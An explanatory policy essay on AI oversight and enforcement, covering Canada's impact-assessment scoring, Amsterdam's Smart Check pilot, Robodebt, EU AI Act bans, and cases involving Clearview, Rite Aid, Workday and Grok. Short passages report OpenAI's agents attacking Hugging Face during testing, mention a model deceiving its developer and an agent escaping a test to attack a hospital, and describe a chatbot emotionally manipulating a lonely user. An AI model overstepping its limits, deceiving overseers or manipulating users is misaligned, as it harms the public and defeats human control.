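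An agency must report a tool that uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. Agencies apply this test unevenly. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) found that the city's list included a free version of Google's Gemini that one department had used to draw an app icon. The Department of Buildings reported no tools. At a City Council hearing in October 2024, a council member asked why the list omitted the department's tool for finding façade defects, which the State Comptroller's auditors had identified as AI. An official answered that agencies certify their own compliance and "we accept that certification", according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The department again reported no tools for 2025. It may have a lawful reason, but the technology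 office cannot find out unless the department tells it.

The State Comptroller, whose office also reviewed the hiring law, returned to this problem in a 27 August 2026 report. The city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit of its AI governance. It still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory and no formal process for public complaints, and that agencies could treat risk assessments as voluntary. A resident worried by an entry on the list would therefore have had no dedicated office to take it to. The City Council had passed laws to create one, an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, by June 2026. The budget included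 six posts for it, but the city had announced nothing more when the article appeared.

Auditors in New South Wales found a similar gap in 2026. All ten agencies they examined kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

### How Canada scores a system

Since 2020 Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a scored questionnaire, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, including up to 55 for data, 52 for effects on people and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation and a way to appeal.

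If the safeguards score at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Outside experts review the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Not required | The software |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Required | The software |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Required | A person |
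| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Required | A person |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish the expert review of a system, or a summary of the review, before the system goes live.

A system with a raw score of 90 (53%) and 61 points for safeguards, just under the 80% threshold, stays at level III. One more safeguard point triggers the deduction, which lowers the score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 (45%) and moves the system to level II, where software may decide alone. A single answer, for example about how the department documents feedback, could therefore determine whether a human must make the decision.

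The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Departments that don't know an answer are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk it gives departments a lower score for knowing less. If the team behind the same system didn't know the answers to risk questions worth 10 points, the raw score would fall to 80, or 47%, and the system would drop to level II even without safeguards. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would give the team a reason to find the answers.

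Departments complete the questionnaire themselves and publish the result, which at least lets outsiders dispute it. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that they had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning the immigration agency. Officials who oversee the process told the Forum that quality had improved once lawyers and subject specialists joined the IT staff who used to do the work, though these officials were judging a process they run.

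The defence department did no impact assessment for two AI hiring services it used to recruit executives, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems at over 40 institutions (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). Many of these systems don't make decisions about people and so need no assessment, but for the first time outsiders have a list to compare with the published assessments.

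### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than Canada requires. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, software to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or may receive an unannounced home visit. According to the city's own figures, more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors, and save €2.4 million a year.

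Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud algorithm, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results. Both come from the same investigation, so neither independently confirms the other. But the city released the model's code and ran the journalists' tests on its own confidential data, which gave the journalists better access than most paid auditors get.

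The safeguards were extensive. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier claims, but not on gender, nationality, age or postal code. The city assessed the project's effect on human rights and tested the model for bias. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

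The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, criticized the experiment and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could advise but not veto, and the city continued the experiment.

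That spring the city tried the model on about 11 months of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures show how much the verdict on its fairness depended on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
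| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, no realistic model can equalise all of these measures. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weight of past cases in training, which nearly closed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. The same change widened a gap between full-time parents and others, which the city hadn't tested for.

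In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. (The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel.) In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

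The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean wrongly flagging 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, rightly concluded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted another year of testing.

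A pilot on live cases and political accountability stopped Smart Check after the assessments had failed to. All the official reviewers had passed it, and only the pilot exposed its failure. Groot Wassink also had to defend the project before an elected council, and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm there. Supporters of careful review can still point out that the city set its criteria in advance, measured the results on real cases and stopped when the model failed, none of which Michigan did with MiDAS.

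The case is weaker evidence that no process, however careful, could make such software acceptable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, held that view from the start, because he considers it wrong to judge people by data on others' past behaviour. The pilot couldn't have settled that question, whatever its result. The city needed to decide it before spending four years on the model, yet members of the city council heard of the project only in March 2023. The public couldn't have learned of it earlier from the national Algorithm Register, because the city submitted Smart Check to it only that spring. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, now lists three impact assessments and the status "Out of use".

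Nobody knows whether stopping Smart Check reduced harm. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

### Voluntary databases and legal duties

Amsterdam looked for failures deliberately, but most failures come to light only when somebody reports them. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press articles, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. Developers can search both to find mistakes to avoid. The operators cannot compel companies to hand over records, and both collections miss harms that the press never reports, such as a wrongly rejected job application.

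The law can require companies to report incidents that only they know about. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify. But the duty will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, and vendors can't report discrimination if they haven't checked for it.

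California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition of an incident includes physical harm from a loss of control and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. Regulators would learn more if developers had to report near misses, because these are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

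Neither kind of report measures how often AI causes harm. The number of reports is

reports = uses × harm rate × share of harms reported,

and usually only the left-hand side is known. Suppose people use a medical chatbot 10 million times in a year, it harms them once in 10,000 uses, and they report 5% of the harms. That makes 50 reports. The next year use doubles, the harm rate falls to 0.4 in 10,000, and a new reporting law raises the share reported to 10%. There are now 80 reports. The count has risen by 60% while the harm rate has fallen by 60%.

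Comparisons between companies mislead in the same way, because the firm that looks hardest for incidents will have the longest list. Robotaxi operators' crash reports are more useful because a crash is hard to miss and regulators can ask for the miles driven to calculate a crash rate. For other systems, an authority could estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample of ordinary cases. Incident reports are better used to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

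### How long it took to stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wasn't AI in any modern sense, produced many reports. From 2016, software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported to the benefits office with their annual income from the tax office, spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that this person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and flag it as undeclared income. Recipients then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

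| Date | Who acted | Power over the scheme | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2017 | Press and campaigners | None | The government defended the scheme |
| March 2017 | A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Could set aside one person's debt | He ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt; the department neither appealed nor stopped |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Could recommend | The department improved its letters and procedures |
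| June 2017 | A Senate committee | Could recommend | It called for a halt; the scheme continued |
| February and June 2019 | Two recipients, with Victoria Legal Aid | Could seek a binding ruling | They challenged their debts in the Federal Court |
| November 2019 | The government, then the Federal Court | Could end the practice | The government stopped relying on averaging alone; eight days later the court declared a debt invalid |

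The scheme continued for almost three years after the first wave of press coverage. By the time it ended, it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

The tribunal reached the right answer within months, but its rulings at that level weren't published and bound nobody beyond the case, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal by the department would have put the question before judges in public. Instead, the department accepted each loss and kept applying the rule to everyone who didn't complain. A royal commission later found that officials had also misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legal basis.

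Better paperwork before launch might not have helped. Canada requires departments to consult their lawyers when they first conceive an automated system, but Australian government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and the officials responsible went ahead anyway. The government gave way only when it faced a judgment that it couldn't confine to one claimant, and after its Solicitor-General had advised that it would lose. If it had been required to publish tribunal rulings against an automated system, and either appeal them or apply them to everyone in the same position, it would have had to make that decision in 2017.

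## Enforceable limits: bans, orders and penalties

Recommendations didn't stop Robodebt, but the prospect of a binding judgment did. A limit on an AI system is enforceable if someone other than the party it restricts can detect a breach, attribute it and punish it. That requires four conditions:

1. The rule defines the forbidden act well enough that two honest inspectors would usually agree on whether it happened.
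2. Outsiders can detect a breach.
3. They can identify someone answerable, whom a court or regulator can reach.
4. The sanction costs more than the breach earns.

A limit that fails one condition is weak however well it meets the others. For example, even a very large fine won't deter a website's owner if nobody can identify them.

### A clear ban, a vague ban and a pledge

The EU's AI Act contains both clear and vague prohibitions, and the White House Accord is a voluntary pledge.

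| | Ban on apps made to undress people in photographs | Ban on harmful manipulation by AI | Accord's promise to engage an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act defined? | Mostly | Poorly | Partly, since the Accord doesn't say who counts as independent |
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Yes, by trying the app | Rarely without the company's own data | Only if the company reveals whom it hired and for what |
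| Is someone answerable? | The app's maker, if anyone can find them | Usually a known company | Six named companies |
| What is the sanction? | A fine and removal from the market | The same | Bad publicity |

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will be heartbroken if they log off. The manipulation ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Inspectors might disagree about whether the message is manipulative, and the company could spend years disputing whether the harm is "significant". But vague wording can cover techniques invented after legislators wrote the ban, and it makes it harder for companies to work out exactly how much they can get away with.

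A pledge can also gain some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a false public statement to customers as deception, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had would risk enforcement action.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned several uses of AI, including:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm
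- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped child

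The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The first rule is easy to apply, but the second requires judgement. For example, the regulation doesn't specify whether safeguards are adequate if they block 490 of an inspector's 500 forbidden requests. The bans started before the Commission's guidelines on them were final. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness'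 *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

The ban on intimate imagery is narrower than its nickname, the "nudification" ban, suggests. It applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the regulation excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show neither. The ban therefore probably does not cover software that makes a picture of an adult colleague in a bikini without her consent, though other laws may forbid it.

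The EU's ban on using AI nudification apps applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses such an app. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph may well commit a crime under national law, but the AI Act is aimed at the company that supplied the app.

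### Who enforces the bans

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The 2026 regulation gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. The Office would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle one about a small firm's nudification app that runs on someone else's model.

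The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to give it access to a system, enter business premises, copy and seal records, and question staff. It can also order a company to keep its data, so that routine deletion of logs doesn't destroy evidence. If a company under investigation offers to change its product, the Office can make the offer binding and fine the company for breaking it.

A company that defies an order can also face a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, or €137 million after 100 days.

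National authorities are less ready to enforce the Act. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 countries had named both required kinds of authority. Twelve had partly met the requirement, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named none.

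Even these figures may overstate how many countries are ready. The tracker lists Denmark as ready because a 2025 law named its authorities, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor. The law may cover only some of the Act's rules, which would explain the difference. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*, but these are slow.

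The AI Office has a full set of powers but few people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. They must check the claims of developers that each employ thousands.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As of early December, no fine or withdrawal order under the Act appears to have been publicly reported.

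The Commission has, however, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On the day the nudification ban began, it also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users.

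Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter is premature as a judgment of the Office, because four months is a short time for an investigation that must withstand a court challenge. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, which is a sensible way to begin if the companies believe that tougher measures may follow.

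The law itself is part of the difficulty. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). More inspectors wouldn't help much if the Act doesn't cover the conduct.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever its gain exceeded the expected penalty:

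expected penalty = probability of detection × fine.

If the fine is €35 million and the company has a 1% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is €350,000. The fine then deters only breaches that would earn less than that. To deter a breach worth €5 million, the chance would have to exceed 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%.

A limit is enforceable only if regulators can detect a breach, identify the company responsible, win the case and collect the penalty. Suppose they notice 20% of breaches, identify the company behind half of those, win half of the resulting cases, and collect the money in a fifth of the cases they win. The chance that a company pays for a given breach is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. Because the probabilities multiply, the expected penalty is zero if the regulator never collects, however good its inspectors are.

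The maximum fine for breaching the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two.

| Company | Annual turnover | Largest fine for a banned practice | Expected penalty at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small app maker | €2 million | €140,000 | €1,400 |
| Larger company | €300 million | €35 million | €350,000 |
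| Multinational | €10 billion | €700 million | €7 million |

The small app maker is the most likely of the three to sell a nudification app. Its expected fine is 0.07% of its turnover, which almost any profit margin would cover.

Raising the chance of a fine from 1% to 10% would deter as much as raising the fine tenfold. The extra inspections should be fairly cheap for this ban, because an inspector can download an app and try it on a photograph of a consenting colleague. A small team that tested the 200 most popular image apps every month might achieve more than another increase in the maximum fine.

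The calculation leaves out much of what companies fear. A regulator can order a product off the market, an app store can remove it, customers can leave, and in some countries managers can go to prison. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits. If being caught would also cost the larger company €65 million in lost European sales, its total loss would be €100 million, and a 1% chance of being caught would deter violations worth up to €1 million to it.

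Other factors also make fines a weaker deterrent than they appear. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company may be fined five years after the violation, when the managers responsible have left. The owner of a small app can also close the company and open another. If a ban is vague, a cautious company may drop a lawful product rather than risk being fined by mistake.

### Orders to stop: Rite Aid and SyRI

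From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one five-day period, the system flagged the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 stores across the country. Stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods were more likely to get false alerts.

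In December 2023 the FTC obtained an order barring Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The ban is easy to check because a store either runs such a system or doesn't. Deleting the algorithms takes away what the company gained from the violation.

But the order changed little in the stores, since Rite Aid had switched the system off more than three years earlier, when Reuters was investigating it. The order could only stop the company from starting again, and Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than halfway through the ban. The case may have made other retailers more careful, but that effect is hard to measure.

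In the Netherlands, a lawsuit ended the use of SyRI (System Risk Indication), a fraud-detection system authorized by legislation. SyRI combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people for investigation, and the authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

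The Dutch state had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, so the court couldn't check how it worked and counted the secrecy against the state. The Wisconsin court couldn't examine COMPAS either, but it let judges keep using it. The Dutch approach gives governments a good reason to keep their systems auditable. The SyRI ruling also applied to everyone at once, whereas each tribunal decision on Robodebt applied only to the case before it.

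The ruling didn't end data-driven fraud detection in the Netherlands. Amsterdam went on developing Smart Check, and in 2024 parliament passed a law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies. The court objected to SyRI's lack of transparency and safeguards, not to risk scoring as such, so a government could try again with a better-documented system. That is reasonable if the new safeguards work, but people who object to the scoring itself won only a temporary halt.

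### Sexualised images made by Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, had built the image tool into X, so the results appeared publicly under the victims' posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that some 23,000 appeared to show children.

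| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X | It limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | They blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | It opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | He opened an investigation |
| 14 January | X | It said it would stop Grok on the network from editing real people into revealing clothing |
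| 23 January–1 February | Malaysia, then Indonesia | They restored access after X promised safeguards |
| 26 January | European Commission | It opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |

X changed the product within about three weeks, before anyone had fined it over these images. Losing access to whole countries and the bad publicity probably both helped persuade it, but the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

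The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise photographs of colleagues, often adding that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, after X had announced its restrictions. With samples this small, the drop could be due to chance. Meanwhile, Grok's public account was producing fewer of these images. Pressure therefore changed Grok's public output much more than its private responses, so regulators have good reason to test a remedy before they lift a block.

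The AI Office would now enforce the new EU ban against Grok if Grok lacked adequate safeguards. But many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis, which the ban probably doesn't cover, so the Commission would still need the Digital Services Act for those.

### Fines that nobody collected

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database by copying billions of photographs from websites, and sells searches of it to police. Several European data-protection authorities found this unlawful.

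| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that the company has paid any of it. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the UK fine in 2023, ruling that the law didn't apply to Clearview's work for foreign police. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

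The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in their countries and to delete those it had. Its database still grew from about 3 billion photographs in 2020 to more than 30 billion by the time of the Dutch fine. Clearview meets the first two conditions for an enforceable limit, since nobody disputes what it did and the company is easy to identify, but the authorities cannot make it comply.

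An American lawsuit did more than the European fines to limit who could use Clearview's system. In 2022 Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States, and to police in Illinois for five years. Police elsewhere in the country could still buy searches. The settlement involved no comparable fine, but an Illinois judge can enforce it against Clearview, which has American staff, customers and bank accounts.

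European regulators have other ways to apply pressure. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could face heavy fines, and said it was looking at whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Directors who might want to visit Europe have more to lose from enforcement than a company with no assets there.

### Lawsuits as private enforcement

People harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for a regulator. This matters most where the regulator is weak, as New York City's was with hiring tools. Lawsuits also strengthen deterrence by making breaches more likely to be caught, because thousands of potential claimants and their lawyers are looking for them.

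A single rejected applicant rarely has enough at stake to justify paying for a lawsuit against a software company. Suppose a biased tool costs each of 10,000 people $5,000 in lost wages, and a lawsuit costs $2 million. No one would sue alone, but their combined claims would be worth $50 million. American law allows people to combine such claims, and Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows how large a combined case can become.

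Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. The 2024 ruling on vendors' liability let the case continue, and in May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. The action was provisionally open to people aged 40 or over whom the software had kept from advancing since September 2020. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large.

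By June 2026 no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and there is no public evidence that Workday has changed it because of the case. Even so, the suit has already changed vendors' incentives, because they now risk paying damages to everyone a biased tool wrongly screens out. Before 2024, they could hope that only their customers would be held liable.

Discrimination is still hard to detect, since the applicants have neither their scores nor Workday's bias-testing data. Private suits are also slow, and Workday could settle by paying the claimants without disclosing anything about the software or changing it. A court order requiring Workday to test each new version and report the results would do more to protect future applicants.

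In the EU, people can also go to court to enforce the AI Act's bans, as EUbusiness notes. But a ban gives victims little compensation unless liability law provides it. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability, and that other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

### Models that nobody can recall

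When a company offers a model only through its own website, a regulator can order it to add a filter or close the service, and the change reaches every user at once. But if a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy the file and run it on their own computer, and no order can retrieve all the copies. Even if a regulator got 99% of 10,000 downloaded copies deleted, 100 would remain, and people could make new copies from any of them.

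The developer also can't see what people do with the model or repair it later. Users can often remove a safety filter by deleting a line of code, or undo safety training with a small amount of retraining. The new EU bans hold a developer responsible only for results that users can get without "significant technical modification". Deleting a line of code surely doesn't count as significant and a week of retraining by a specialist probably does, but there will be disputes about the cases in between, such as a free program that does the retraining in an hour with one click.

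For released weights, the limit has to take effect before publication. Of the measures the regulation lists for suppliers, cleaning the training data is probably the most durable. A model trained on few sexual images is worse at making them, and a user can't change that by deleting a filter. An evaluator could test the model by attacking it as a determined user would, including by retraining it, and the developer could then decide not to release it. The regulation provides for such tests even with child abuse material, where national law gives evaluators a legal defence.

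After a model is published, regulators have to look beyond whoever published it. They can pursue those who build it into a nudification app, the sites that host altered versions, and the app stores and search engines that lead people to the app. EUbusiness reports that app stores are often the main way users find these apps, so removing the apps from stores should stop many casual users, though not someone who can run a model at home.

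A general ban on releasing model weights would be a mistake. Released weights let outside auditors examine a model as closely as they like without the developer's permission, and no company can quietly change a copy that a hospital has tested and stored. The case for a ban depends on how much harm could come from a single copy that cannot be recalled. It is weak for a translation model and much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

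### Developers beyond a regulator's reach

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This is a threat to large developers with European customers, because the EU can cut off their revenue there without having to collect money abroad. An anonymous developer with a website and a few thousand subscribers has much less to lose.

Intermediaries are again the best way to reach such developers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudification sites, many of them based abroad. The office later reported that ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. This doesn't show that harm fell, because users may have moved to other sites or reached the blocked ones through software that hides their location. Payment companies could make the business harder to run under a new name by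 refusing to process payments, since operators have little reason to run a site that can't charge for images.

The EU can't pressure a developer by restricting access to its market if the developer doesn't sell there. The developer can still affect Europe, for instance if an agent escapes from a test in another country and attacks a European hospital. Only the government of the country where the developer works can inspect the laboratory or stop the test. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries, but that the United States opposes international regulation. American participation matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States.
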